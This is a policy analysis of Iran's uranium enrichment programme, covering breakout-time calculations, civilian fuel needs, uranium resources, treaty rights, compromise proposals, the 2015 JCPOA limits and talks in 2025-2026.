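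### Why the powers wanted six to twelve months

John Kerry, the American secretary of state, had said in April that the United States wanted a breakout time of six to twelve months. Iran's breakout time was then about two months.

Einhorn took the same range from discussion among people outside government. To explain why a long breakout time might be needed, he described what governments would probably do if they found Iran making weapons-grade uranium. They would first clarify ambiguous evidence and try private diplomacy. The IAEA's board would meet and might refer the matter to the Security Council, which would debate sanctions. Other countries would be more likely to accept military force once these steps had failed. He thought the steps could take many months, and that Iran would be less likely to start if it expected to be stopped before it finished.

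He called the choice of a breakout time, such as six or twelve months, "a political judgment", because the expectation of quick detection and a severe response might deter Iran even if the time were shorter.

His argument does not depend on Iran already planning a bomb. American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had disbanded its organised weapons programme in 2003 and had kept the option of building a bomb, but had not decided whether to build one. The powers wanted to influence what a future Iranian government might decide, and even a sincere statement in 2014 that the programme was civilian could not determine what that government would do.

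### A worked example

Breakout time is roughly the separative work needed for one bomb divided by the plant's capacity. The usual benchmark for a bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in just under 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. The Washington Institute gives a figure of 170 SWU for each kilogram of this enriched uranium, if the plant starts with natural uranium and leaves tails of 0.4 percent. The total is about 4,700 SWU, or 5,000 when rounded. A plant with a capacity of 10,000 SWU a year would take half a year, and one with 190,000 would take about ten days.

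A stock of low-enriched uranium shortens both times, because the plant has already done most of the separative work. Making a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes only 63 SWU starting from uranium at 3.67 percent, slightly richer than what Iran was making in 2014, and 18 SWU starting from 19.75 percent. The times in the table follow by arithmetic.

| Starting material | Work for one bomb | 4,000 SWU a year | 10,000 SWU a year | 100,000 SWU a year | 190,000 SWU a year |
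|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,000 SWU | 15 months | 6 months | 18 days | 10 days |
| Uranium at 3.67 percent | 1,760 SWU | 5 months | 2 months | 6 days | 3 days |
| Uranium at 19.75 percent | 490 SWU | 6 weeks | 18 days | 2 days | 1 day |

These times are too short for a real plant, because they assume every machine works perfectly and operators can switch to weapons-grade production at once. Glaser and colleagues allow two weeks just for reconnecting the cascades. The Institute for Science and International Security and centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia made more detailed estimates, which Einhorn used. In those estimates, 6,000 IR-1s with enough 3.5 percent uranium would take about six months, compared with about four by simple division.

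A larger stock shortens the time to a bomb only up to a point. Iran would need 1,000 to 1,200 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride at 3.5 percent to make one bomb without using any natural uranium. By July 2014 it was due to have about 7,600 kilograms enriched to less than 5 percent, so halving that stock would not have changed the time needed for a first bomb. Below 1,000 kilograms, every reduction lengthens that time. In the detailed estimates, the same 6,000 IR-1s needed about six months with 1,500 kilograms in stock and twelve months with 500.

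### Why a plant for one reactor cannot pass

To leave a year between a decision to build a bomb and having one, a plant that starts from natural uranium can have a capacity of no more than about 5,000 SWU. A plant that fuels Bushehr would need 100,000 SWU by the Princeton estimate or 190,000 by Iran's, which is 20 or 38 times that limit. Nicoullaud concluded that differences in capacity above 100,000 SWU no longer mattered for non-proliferation, so the powers had no reason to prefer one estimate over the other on breakout grounds.

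Reducing the stock of low-enriched uranium would not solve the problem at this scale. Even with no stock, a plant of 190,000 SWU would need only ten days to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, less than the time Glaser and colleagues allow for reconnecting the cascades. The plant would also soon build up a stock, because low-enriched uranium is its product. Bushehr uses about 27 tonnes a year, so a plant that supplied it would produce enough starting material for a bomb roughly every ten days.

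These numbers do not depend on why Iran built the plant, so the breakout time would still be ten days if its leaders wanted only reactor fuel. CNAS accepted that a programme of this size could in theory supply power plants, as Tehran said it intended, but warned that it could also let Iran produce bomb material too quickly for anyone to stop it.

Einhorn wrote that the needs of Iran's civilian programme and the limits required to prevent a quick breakout were less at odds than they appeared. This was true of research reactors, but not once a power reactor was included. He cited a proposal by the Institute for Science and International Security to cap enrichment capacity at 3,600 SWU, equal to about 4,000 IR-1s, with matching limits on stocks. The institute meant this to keep breakout time at six months or more, and Einhorn thought it would still provide for Iran's planned research reactors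 for many years. He objected that the capacity needed for the Darkhovin power reactor would give Iran a much greater breakout capability than the United States would accept, and added that the reactor was many years away. He would presumably have made the first objection even if the reactor had been nearly finished.

So breakout time, more than civilian need, determined what the powers would accept. They could defend this priority because Iran could import fuel, whereas they had no other way to lengthen the time Iran would need to make a bomb. If they underestimated Iran's needs, Iran would have to keep importing fuel and risk interruptions, but if Iran later decided to build a bomb, they might face a nuclear-armed state after a few weeks' warning. This defence depends on a reliable foreign supply, which Iran did not trust it would have.

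### Why Iran and not others

Any commercial enrichment plant would fail the same test. Goldston, Walker and Glaser calculated that operators of a reference plant with a capacity of 4 million SWU a year could produce enough material for 17 bombs a month if they reconfigured one-eighth of it. But the researchers also thought that unattended monitoring equipment could detect this quickly.

On 12 July the American official said that nobody should have an industrial-scale programme because fuel was available on the open market. A reporter observed that the United States had one itself. The official replied that it was one of the original nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that Washington tried to limit enrichment in countries outside that group. Another reporter brought up Argentina, which had developed enrichment in secret under a military junta and had just announced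 an industrial-scale plant. The official said that every situation was "sui generis to some extent" and that Iran had been violating its obligations for over a decade.

The powers were therefore restricting Iran because of its record, and they used the breakout calculation to decide how tightly. So they could offer it freedom of choice later, once it had shown over many years that it was complying. But a plant of 190,000 SWU would have the same breakout time in 2035 as in 2014. Shortly before the final agreement, Albright (2015), in *Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, told the Senate that any expansion from the agreement's thirteenth year should have a legitimate economic rationale and meet a clear civilian need. The institute he headed, the Institute for Science and International Security, had argued for strict limits, and he was now relying on a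 test of need for the years after those limits relaxed.

### Objections to the breakout calculation

Gareth Porter objected in an IPS article that Kerry could have had his six to twelve months without deep cuts in centrifuges, by having Iran reduce its stock of low-enriched uranium and avoid building up another. Iran had already agreed to convert newly enriched gas into oxide powder, which it would have to turn back into gas before enriching it further.

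The table above partly supports Porter. At 10,000 SWU, removing the stock lengthens the time from about two months to six, the bottom of Kerry's range of six to twelve months. Iran would also have had to put its idle machines out of reach, because with every machine running it could have done the work in about three months. Porter's proposal was a reasonable alternative to cutting the number of machines Iran was running in 2014, but it would not have made 190,000 SWU acceptable.

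Another objection is that Iran would still have to build a bomb after producing enough uranium for one. The Washington Institute notes that some thought this would take two more years, while others believed Iran might already have done most of the work. If the longer estimate was right, the powers had more time than their calculation allowed. They may have preferred not to rely on that estimate because inspectors can watch a large enrichment plant, but a few dozen kilograms of metal are easy to hide.

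In *Revisiting Enrichment for Bushehr*, Mark Hibbs (2014) questioned whether breakout was the right danger to measure. He wrote that states seeking nuclear weapons had mostly used secret, dedicated programmes rather than diverting material from declared plants. He thought the negotiators had turned the talks into "a numbers game" to reassure critics in Israel and Congress. Einhorn had called any demand for more than a few thousand IR-1s a "show-stopper", and Hibbs feared that such a rigid limit would prevent a deal that gave inspectors much better access.

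This is a serious objection to treating breakout time as the measure of safety. A limit on Natanz does not restrict a plant that inspectors don't know about, and a slightly larger declared programme might be worth accepting in exchange for better inspections. To detect a secret programme, Einhorn himself wanted monitoring of uranium mines and centrifuge workshops that went well beyond the IAEA's standard rules.

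But it is a poor argument for a plant the size Iran wanted. Hibbs did not use it to justify one, and wrote that Khamenei's figure did not "even remotely" reflect Iran's practical needs. A secret plant needs centrifuges, and a country that makes thousands of them every year has more opportunity to divert some. If Iran developed the 10 SWU machines it hoped for, 500 of them could enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb a year. The Institute for Science and International Security warned that a manufacturing complex large enough to equip a fuel plant for Bushehr would be difficult to monitor even in the best circumstances. Glaser and colleagues were more confident, because inspectors could keep finished parts in supervised storage and would quickly notice if any were removed. But this would not reveal parts that Iran had never declared.

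## The case that no civilian need justifies enrichment in Iran

The six powers found that Iran's reactors created almost no present need for enrichment, but they were still willing to let Iran keep a few thousand centrifuges. A stricter view holds that they should have let it keep none. On this view, Iran may build as many power reactors as it likes, but it can buy the fuel for all of them, so no civilian need justifies an enrichment plant of any size.

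People who make this case usually do not object to Iran's reactors. In October 2010, while Iran was loading Russian fuel into Bushehr for the first time, Hillary Clinton, then American secretary of state, said that the United States did not regard the reactor as a threat and that its problem was with Natanz and the site near Qom. *Iran's commercial reactor is not the problem* (Yurman, 2010) quotes her and Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists, who thought the Russian guarantee of fuel "actually undermines Iran's claim it needs its uranium enrichment plants". Russia would also take back the spent fuel, so Iran could not extract plutonium from it, an arrangement Oelrich compared to a lease. If he was right, Bushehr weakened the case for Natanz, even though Iranian officials cited the reactor as their main reason for enriching.

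Some opponents of a ban accept part of this argument. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that Iran should be allowed limited enrichment, but agreed that many countries run nuclear power plants without making their own fuel and that giving up enrichment would be the best outcome for non-proliferation.

### Whether an enrichment plant could pay for itself

A commercial enrichment plant serves many reactors. Goldston and colleagues used a reference plant with a capacity of 4 million SWU a year. Even by Iran's high estimate of what a reactor like Bushehr needs, that plant could fuel 21 of them, and Iran had one.

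At $100 per SWU, roughly the market price in 2014, a foreign supplier would charge $10 million to enrich a year's fuel for Bushehr by the Princeton estimate, or $19 million by Iran's. A plant in Iran could save at most that much each year, before paying for its machines, buildings, electricity and staff.

The IR-1, the centrifuge Iran could actually make in quantity, does about $80 worth of enrichment a year. To recover its money in ten years, Iran would have to build, house and run each one for no more than $800 in total. A modern Western machine does about $5,000 worth of enrichment a year, so a commercial company can make a profit at prices at which a plant full of IR-1s would lose money.

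Iranian officials wanted their own fuel as insurance against losing their supplier, and did not claim it would be cheap. They used an estimate that an idle Bushehr would cost Iran about $200 million a year, at least ten times the enrichment bill. A government that expected long interruptions might reasonably pay for an enrichment plant that lost money in every normal year. But the reserve of fuel reloads that Einhorn suggested would prevent the same loss until it ran out.

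Iran's declared goal was long-term energy independence. It has some of the world's largest gas reserves, yet in the mid-2000s it was burning off gas at its oil fields and importing petrol. Spending on gas processing and refineries would have reduced its dependence on foreign suppliers fairly quickly, and the nuclear programme may have delayed this by competing for the same capital.

The economic argument shows that an enrichment plant for one reactor is a bad investment, but it is weaker evidence about why Iran wanted one. Sina Azodi, a specialist in Middle East politics at George Washington University, told Stimson that Iran insists on enrichment "for both historical reasons and nationalism". A government that wanted either prestige or the option of a bomb would build an uneconomic plant.

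The argument also becomes weaker as the number of reactors grows. The twenty reactors in Iran's official plan could use nearly all the output of a commercial enrichment plant, but Iran does not have enough uranium to fuel them.

### Uranium that Iran would have to import anyway

Olli Heinonen, who ran the IAEA's inspections until 2010, made this argument in *Uranium resources* (2014), which Harvard's Belfer Center published two months after Khamenei's speech. He used the "Red Book", a survey of the world's uranium by the OECD and the IAEA. The AEOI had supplied the survey's data on Iran, so Iranian officials could hardly call the data biased against Iran.

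According to those data, Bushehr needs 160 tonnes of natural uranium a year. The mine at Gachine and the mill at Ardakan together produced about 70 tonnes, and Iran's total recoverable resources at the two sites were about 1,000 tonnes. Iran expected its needs to rise steeply as it built more reactors. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these figures.

| Reactors | Natural uranium needed each year | Share covered by 70 tonnes a year | How long 1,000 tonnes would last |
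|---|---|---|---|
| Bushehr-1 | 160 tonnes | 44 percent | 6 years |
| Fleet planned for 2020 | At least 590 tonnes | 12 percent | 20 months |
| Fleet planned for 2035 | At least 1,230 tonnes | 6 percent | 10 months |

Iran's uranium deposits would run out sooner if Salehi was right that Bushehr uses 30 tonnes of enriched uranium a year. Yurman puts the enrichment of the reactor's first fuel at about 4.6 percent. Making 30 tonnes at that level, with tails of 0.3 percent, would take about 310 tonnes of natural uranium, nearly twice what the AEOI reported to the Red Book. At that rate, the deposits would last the reactor about three years.

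Iran could make its ore last longer by reducing the uranium-235 left in the tails from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, which would save about 18 percent of the uranium but take about 23 percent more separative work. A shortage of uranium is therefore a reason to want a larger enrichment plant. Even with this saving, Iran would have far less uranium than one reactor needs.

In a 2003 debate in Iran's parliament, when only the Saghand uranium mine was known, several members questioned whether it made sense to invest in nuclear power if domestic ore could supply only 15 to 20 percent of a single reactor's needs.

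Heinonen concluded that enriching uranium at home would not make Iran independent. A reactor operator has to secure uranium, conversion, enrichment and fuel fabrication, and a break at any stage stops the supply. He thought a country unable to buy enrichment would probably have the same trouble buying uranium. Uranium from Iran's own ore was also expensive, at $80 to $130 a kilogram when the world spot price was $63. Using it for the 160 tonnes Bushehr needs each year would add $3 million to $11 million to the annual fuel bill, though the difference would shrink or vanish if world prices rose.

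Iran's shortage of uranium is close to decisive against the idea that it could fuel twenty reactors from its own resources. It is less damaging to Iran's narrower argument that enrichment would insure Bushehr against an interruption in fuel supply. By the AEOI's lower figure, 1,000 tonnes would keep the reactor running through a six-year interruption, provided Iran had mined the ore in advance. Iran could also buy natural uranium before an interruption and store it. Heinonen himself wrote that the shortage "reduces the scope of what Iran can and should produce", which is an argument for a smaller programme rather than for zero enrichment.

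### A right without a test of need

Iran replies that the law does not require it to show a need. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to "develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". It does not make the right depend on how many reactors a state has, what its fuel costs or whether someone else would sell it fuel. If the right covers enrichment, a state with no power reactor could build an enrichment plant, as long as the purpose was peaceful and inspectors had access.

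The treaty never mentions enrichment, so whether the right covers it is disputed. Perkovich (2006), in *Defining Iran's Nuclear Rights*, points out that there is no explicit right to possess enrichment technology and no specific prohibition. Iran considers enrichment part of the "production" of nuclear energy. It can add that other treaty members without nuclear weapons, including Japan, Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands, enrich uranium. Opponents of Iran's claim can answer that the treaty merely leaves enrichment unregulated, and that a state's freedom to enrich does not oblige others to accept or assist it.

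The disagreement affects which side has to justify its position. If enrichment is a right, the powers must explain why they want to restrict it. If the treaty merely does not forbid it, they can bargain over it like any other activity, and Iran has to persuade them.

Article IV protects nuclear activities only "in conformity with" the articles that forbid the spread of nuclear weapons, and the IAEA had found violations by Iran going back to the mid-1980s. Perkovich's main objection was that Iran had therefore lost, "at least temporarily", the full enjoyment of its nuclear rights, and that the dispute was about enforcement. This argument supports only a suspension. The Security Council's 2006 resolution did not require Iran to stop permanently, and Perkovich expected negotiations on the conditions under which it could enrich again once it had restored confidence. A permanent ban would need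 a different justification, such as the risk that any enrichment plant in Iran would pose.

The interim accord of 2013 complicated Iran's position. By accepting an enrichment programme "consistent with practical needs", Iran agreed to a test that the treaty does not contain. But the test was temporary, and Iran accepted it in a bargain that brought sanctions relief and let it keep some enrichment. Iran did not concede that the law required such a limit.

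Politically, though, Iran probably did make a concession by arguing from need. Early in 2014 Araghchi had claimed a right, telling Sherman that the decision was Iran's alone. When Khamenei justified 190,000 SWU by need, he gave the powers grounds to check the reactors, the fuel contracts and the arithmetic. Opponents could then question what any of Iran's capacity was for, and argue that Iran had no civilian need for enrichment.

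### Zero enrichment in the talks of 2025 and 2026

The American position was unclear when talks with Iran resumed in April 2025. On 14 April Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, said on television that Iran did not need to enrich beyond 3.67 percent, the limit in the 2015 agreement, which would have left room for a small plant making reactor fuel. The next day he said Iran must stop and eliminate its enrichment programme. Stimson wrote that contradictory statements by Trump and his advisers had caused confusion over what the United States was demanding.

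Iran consistently refused to sign an agreement that ended enrichment on its territory, but it was prepared to send its most highly enriched uranium abroad, limit future enrichment levels and cooperate with inspectors. It also seemed open to a multinational consortium that would enrich uranium for civilian use across the region, but it would not stop its own enrichment while the consortium was being set up. Stimson thought the 2015 agreement had shown that verifiable limits of this kind would be enough.

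The talks collapsed in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked Iran. American strikes halted enrichment, so the demand for zero enrichment became mainly a demand that Iran not rebuild. A second, longer war began in February 2026. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum that June, but Vice President JD Vance later said it provided only for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, lifting the American blockade and talking about the nuclear programme. Liebergen (2026), in *Iran's uranium enrichment explained*, reported on 24 June that Iran was still refusing to give up enrichment.

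By the autumn of 2026, the argument had moved to the uranium Iran had enriched to 60 percent. Iran had about 440 kilograms of it before the strikes of 2025. Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes well over nine-tenths of the separative work needed for a bomb, and Bushehr cannot use uranium enriched to that level. On 27 September 2026, Araghchi, by then foreign minister, said that enrichment to 60 percent was for peaceful purposes and did not breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Russian newspaper report *Арагчи* (Vedomosti, 2026).

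In an interview on 5 October, Bogage (2026, *Transcript of US Vice President Vance interview in Alaska*) asked Vance how Iran could convince Washington that it did not want a nuclear weapon. Vance replied, "why do you need 60% enriched fuel?", and said that nobody needed such material for energy production. Araghchi's statement does not answer this question. The treaty sets no limit on enrichment, so making 60 percent uranium under inspection could be lawful even if Iran had no use for it.

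Vance also said that Iran should do "something meaningful on their enrichment capacity". Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether he was retreating from zero enrichment in a final deal or describing a first step towards ending the war. The second reading is more likely, because Vance said in the same interview that the United States would ensure Iran could not rebuild its enrichment facilities. Two months later, on 5 December, The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens* reported that Washington was still resisting any deal that did not end Iranian enrichment and remove the stockpile.

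### Uranium for ships and submarines

In November, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told the Lebanese channel Al Mayadeen that not "a single particle" of enriched material would leave the country (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Iran Will Not Allow Enriched Nuclear Material to Leave the Country*, 11 November 2026). He said that Iran needed the material to design nuclear-powered ships and submarines, and that it had told Moscow it would keep it (MTV Lebanon, *إيران*, 11 November 2026). Russia had offered to take the uranium as part of a deal.

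Rezaei had withdrawn the main concession Iran was offering in 2025. The usual objection to Iranian enrichment is that Iran could buy its reactor fuel from Russia, but this does not answer his argument about submarines, because no country is likely to sell Iran fuel for them. American and British submarines run on uranium enriched above 90 percent, so Vance went too far when he said that Iran could need 60 percent uranium only for a near-weapon capability.

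The claim that Iran needs highly enriched uranium for naval propulsion is weak. Iran has no nuclear-powered vessel, although in 2016 President Rouhani ordered work to start on nuclear propulsion for ships. Designing a naval reactor does not require a stockpile of hundreds of kilograms of fuel. France runs its submarines on low-enriched uranium, so even a real Iranian programme would not need uranium enriched to 60 percent.

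Submarines are not a civilian need either. The treaty forbids nuclear explosives but not other military uses. Standard safeguards agreements let a state withdraw material from normal inspection for naval propulsion, under an arrangement with the IAEA. Rezaei's claim could therefore be compatible with the treaty and still make the stockpile more dangerous, because inspectors could see less of the uranium.

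Rezaei said in the same interview that Iran was not negotiating with Washington, according to Ya Libnan's *Iran won’t allow enriched nuclear material to leave the country* (2026). Ten days later, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that talks had stalled over the stockpile. Mediators were still passing proposals between the two sides, so the discrepancy may only be about what counts as negotiations.

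On 5 December António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed in Doha that Iran reopen the Strait of Hormuz and the United States accept Iran's right to enrich for civilian purposes. He said that the treaty allowed enrichment up to 3.75 percent. The treaty contains no such number, as The Jerusalem Post noted, and he was probably thinking of the 3.67 percent in the 2015 agreement. Iran's mission in Vienna objected the next day that neither the treaty nor any other binding instrument sets a ceiling of 3 percent, according to *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster.

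The mission was right about the ceiling, but the Security Council resolutions of 2006 to 2010 had demanded that Iran stop enriching altogether. Britain, France and Germany say these resolutions came back into force in September 2025, which Iran, Russia and China deny.

Iran's reliance on Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may not last. Araghchi said in Doha that the treaty had failed to protect Iran, and since March Iran's parliament has been considering a bill to withdraw from it. Withdrawal would end Iran's obligations under the treaty, but also its claim to the right the treaty recognises.

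## The compromise case: a small capacity now and more later

Khamenei and Salehi had both said that Iran would not need 190,000 SWU for some years, and several people outside the talks proposed compromises based on that delay. Iran would start with about the capacity it was already running, or less, and expand later. The proposals differed on whether the expansion should depend on a set date, the completion of a reactor or growing confidence in Iran.

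### Four proposals

The most detailed plan came from Glaser and colleagues, the Princeton group that included the former Iranian spokesman Mousavian. For five years Iran would hold its operating capacity at about the existing level while replacing its IR-1s with its idle IR-2ms. It would also develop a better centrifuge and make parts for perhaps 10,000 machines, but keep the parts in storage under IAEA supervision until at least 2019. If each machine could do 10 SWU a year, Iran would have the parts for a plant producing 100,000 SWU a year by the time Russia's fuel contract ended in 2021.

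The group argued that the parts would hardly shorten breakout time, because Iran would need at least six months to assemble and connect a thousand machines. But those machines would roughly double Iran's capacity, so the plan relied on other governments acting within those months.

In the second stage, the new centrifuges would go into a multinational plant serving the Middle East. The parties would spend the five years negotiating the plans for this plant. One possible rule was that no country could both make the centrifuges and host the plant. If those negotiations failed, Iran would still have its store of parts and a strong argument for using them in a plant of its own.

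Nicoullaud's argument also depended on timing. Iran had about nine tonnes of low-enriched uranium, a third of what Bushehr uses in a year. At 10,000 SWU a year, Iran would need about eight more years to make the rest, finishing in 2022, just after the Russian contract ended. Two more Russian reactors might be starting up by then. Iran could fuel the first reactor and Russia the other two. Iran would then need 100,000 to 130,000 SWU a year, including enrichment for its research reactors.

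The plan depended on Russia's cooperation, because Russia could withdraw its guarantee of Bushehr's safety if Iran loaded fuel without its consent. Nicoullaud thought a Russian offer to share the work of making fuel would be enough to validate Iran's view of its "practical needs". If Russia refused, it would probably lose the sale of the two new reactors. A company's interest in selling fuel and reactors would have affected how much enrichment Iran was judged to need.

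Under Hibbs's plan, Iran would also begin at about 10,000 SWU a year, but would send the enriched uranium to the Russian fuel manufacturer TVEL, which would make it into fuel for Bushehr. All of it would be for specific reactors in Iran. By the Princeton estimate, Iran could supply about a tenth of Bushehr's fuel at that capacity. Russia would receive compensation for lost sales.

Under Hibbs's proposal, Iran could run more centrifuges as it did more to answer the IAEA's questions about past weapons work, settle concerns about the Arak reactor and open its sites to inspectors. This gave Iran a reason to cooperate early, but the powers would decide whether it had cooperated enough. Hibbs also wanted the powers to use the years of the agreement to persuade Iran to keep buying most of its fuel abroad.

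Einhorn proposed the strictest version. Iran would keep 2,000 to 6,000 IR-1s under an agreement lasting about twenty years, and the parties would review the limits as its civilian programme developed. If Iran built another research reactor, they could reconsider its enrichment capacity and stocks. If it made enough progress on a power reactor of its own design, it could take part in a multinational enrichment plant outside Iran, but it would not be entitled to a fuel plant at home.

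| Proposal | Capacity at first | Capacity later | What would permit growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaser and colleagues | 7,000 to 10,000 SWU a year for five years | About 100,000 SWU from 2021, preferably in a multinational plant | A date |
| Nicoullaud | 10,000 SWU for six or seven years | 100,000 SWU or more | A date, and Russia's consent |
| Hibbs | 10,000 SWU | No figure | Iran's cooperation |
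| Einhorn | 2,000 to 6,000 IR-1s | No figure | A new reactor, followed by a review |

Setting a date for expansion gave Iran the most certainty and the powers the least, since the date didn't depend on Iran's conduct. A reactor is a better measure of need, but Iran already had one at Bushehr, which Einhorn could leave out only because he expected Russia to keep fuelling it. In his IPS article, Porter suggested combining the approaches by holding a review shortly before the Russian contract ended. Iran could have shown its intentions before then by running down its stock of enriched uranium and not building up another.

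### From the July extension to the final agreement

Einhorn told Al-Monitor (2014) that enrichment capacity was the "hardest single issue" in the talks, and it remained so after the July deadline passed. According to the Arms Control Association, the two sides had reached a basic understanding on stronger inspections, changes to the Arak reactor, a research role for Fordow and a 5 percent ceiling on enrichment, but they still disagreed about the overall size of the programme.

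In testimony to Congress on 18 November, six days before the next deadline, Albright (2014) urged the powers to limit Iran to "a reasonable civilian capability" and greatly lengthen its breakout time. Those aims were compatible only if Bushehr's fuel did not count towards the civilian capability.

The negotiators missed that deadline too and set a new one of 30 June 2015. On 11 January, shortly before talks resumed, Salehi repeated the demand for 190,000 SWU within eight years, but said Iran was ready to get there gradually and would let the powers choose the starting capacity. "They can set the first step but we want to set the last step," he said, according to The Jordan Times' *Iran nuclear chief insists on enrichment ahead of talks* (2015).

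Another account of Salehi's remarks that day suggests that the powers had also shifted their position. Alfoneh (2015), in *Iran Nuclear Chief Reveals Gaps With P5+1*, quotes him as saying that the powers would have no problem with 190,000 SWU towards the end of the agreement. The two sides disagreed about when that would be, because Iran wanted the restrictions to last less than ten years and the powers wanted ten to twenty.

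Alfoneh, an analyst at FDD, concluded that a year of talks had widened the gap. Salehi's words suggest that the gap on enrichment had narrowed, because the two sides were now arguing about when Iran could have its plant rather than whether it could. No American official confirmed his account, but it fits what an American official had said the previous July, that Iran would make its own choices after the agreement.

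The parties announced the outline of a deal on 2 April 2015. Albright told the Senate in June that Iran would keep about 6,000 IR-1s and no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride. A senior negotiator had said that the centrifuge programme would be reversed for ten years, that preparation for full development would last until year 13, and that full development would follow.

The powers got more of what they wanted on duration. Khamenei had rejected ten-year restrictions because "ten years is a lifetime". After the final agreement, the Washington Institute reported on an Iranian article that counted at least fourteen commitments lasting ten years or more.

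### How the agreement dealt with need

Iran and the six powers concluded the 2015 agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in Vienna on 14 July. The UN Security Council endorsed it six days later in *Resolution 2231* (2015). According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015), Iran had to cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds, to 6,104, and could use 5,060 of them for enrichment. The other 1,044 would stay at Fordow, where Iran could not enrich uranium for fifteen years.

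*Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the detailed limits. The limit of 5,060 centrifuges, all IR-1s at Natanz, lasted ten years. For fifteen years Iran could enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent in other forms.

Neither the main text nor the annex gives a figure for the enrichment Iran needed. The preface to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) describes the limits as "mutually determined parameters, consistent with practical needs". The interim accord had used nearly the same words to set a test for a programme the parties had yet to define, but the preface applied them to limits the parties had already chosen.

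Iran got its own wording in the preceding paragraph of the preface, which begins with what "Iran envisions" and promises a "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" from the initial limits to "a commercial programme for exclusively peaceful purposes". The preface does not define a reasonable pace, and a commercial programme could mean a plant to fuel Bushehr or one to fuel twenty reactors. Each side could claim that the agreement had adopted its position on need.

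The parties were more precise about heavy water, the coolant for the Arak reactor. In Annex I they listed Iran's uses for it, estimated its needs at 130 tonnes before the rebuilt reactor started and 90 tonnes afterwards, and required Iran to offer any surplus for export. They could have treated enrichment the same way by listing the reactors and adding up the SWU. They did not, presumably because they would have had to decide whether to include Bushehr.

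The fuel arrangements left Natanz with very little to do:

- Bushehr would run on Russian fuel, which did not count towards the 300 kilograms.
- Iran would seek a foreign supplier for the Tehran Research Reactor, and the powers would provide the enriched uranium if it could not find one.
- The first fuel for the rebuilt Arak reactor would come from abroad, but Iran could make the later loads.
- Future reactors would come with "assurances of supply of necessary fuel".

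Only the Arak reactor would have used uranium enriched at Natanz. The Princeton estimate is that a 20-megawatt version would need about 1,500 SWU a year, less than a third of what 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges could produce. The powers had wanted Arak redesigned to make less plutonium, and the switch from natural to enriched uranium fuel helped create the only need that Natanz could meet.

The 300-kilogram limit on stocks also had little to do with fuel needs. At tails of 0.3 percent, the permitted machines could produce about 1.6 tonnes of hexafluoride a year, enough to reach the limit in ten or eleven weeks. Iran then had to dilute the surplus or exchange it abroad for natural uranium. The plant was too large for the reactors it was meant to supply, but had only about a twentieth of the capacity needed for Bushehr, even by the lower estimate.

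Ministers were to meet at least every two years to review progress, which resembles Einhorn's idea. But the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* provides only for decisions by consensus and does not require the ministers to compare Iran's enrichment capacity with its reactors' fuel needs. The parties also stated that the agreement should not set precedents for other states.

### The long-term enrichment plan

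The annex refers to a separate document, Iran's long-term plan for enrichment and centrifuge research. Iran promised to follow this plan and submit it to the IAEA under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access than standard safeguards. The IAEA would then confirm each year that Iran's enrichment was consistent with the plan.

The parties kept the plan confidential, but the Associated Press obtained it in July 2016. The Institute for Science and International Security had also seen a copy, and its paper *Iran’s Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) quotes the provisions from it. The years in the table run from 16 January 2016, when the agreement took effect.

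| Period | What Iran planned | Enrichment capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 8, to January 2024 | 5,060 IR-1s and small-scale tests of newer models | 4,500 to 5,060 SWU a year |
| Years 9 and 10, to January 2026 | The same IR-1s; production of up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, without rotors | Unchanged |
| Years 11 to 13, to January 2029 | 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s in place of the IR-1s; one full test cascade each of IR-6s and IR-8s | Rising to about 12,500 SWU, or 14,600 with the test cascades |
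| After year 13 | The plan ends | No figure |

For years 11 to 13, the plan avoids the problem of counting unequal machines by tying the number of IR-4s allowed to their performance. Iran could install 3,500 if each did 3.6 SWU a year or less, but only 2,500 if each did 5 or more. Between those points the number falls as performance rises, which keeps the total near 12,500 SWU a year. The limit never falls below 2,500 machines, so Iran could still gain capacity by improving the IR-4 beyond 5 SWU. At 6 SWU each, 2,500 machines would provide 15,000.

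This growth would still not have been enough to fuel Bushehr. By January 2029, more than seven years after the Russian contract was due to end, Iran would have had about a thirteenth of the 190,000 SWU it claimed to need and less than a sixth of the Princeton estimate. The institute understood that Iran meant to expand quickly to 100,000 SWU after that, but the plan does not contain that figure. Iran would also have had to keep to the limits on stocks and enrichment level until January 2031.

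Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* describes the plan as neither restrictive nor binding because it consists of "voluntary commitments". That is too dismissive, since the deal's main text uses "voluntary measures" for what both sides promised, including the limit of 5,060 centrifuges and the lifting of sanctions. The Institute for Science and International Security had the more practical worry that Iran might change its plan and deploy better machines sooner, with no clear way for the powers to do more than object.

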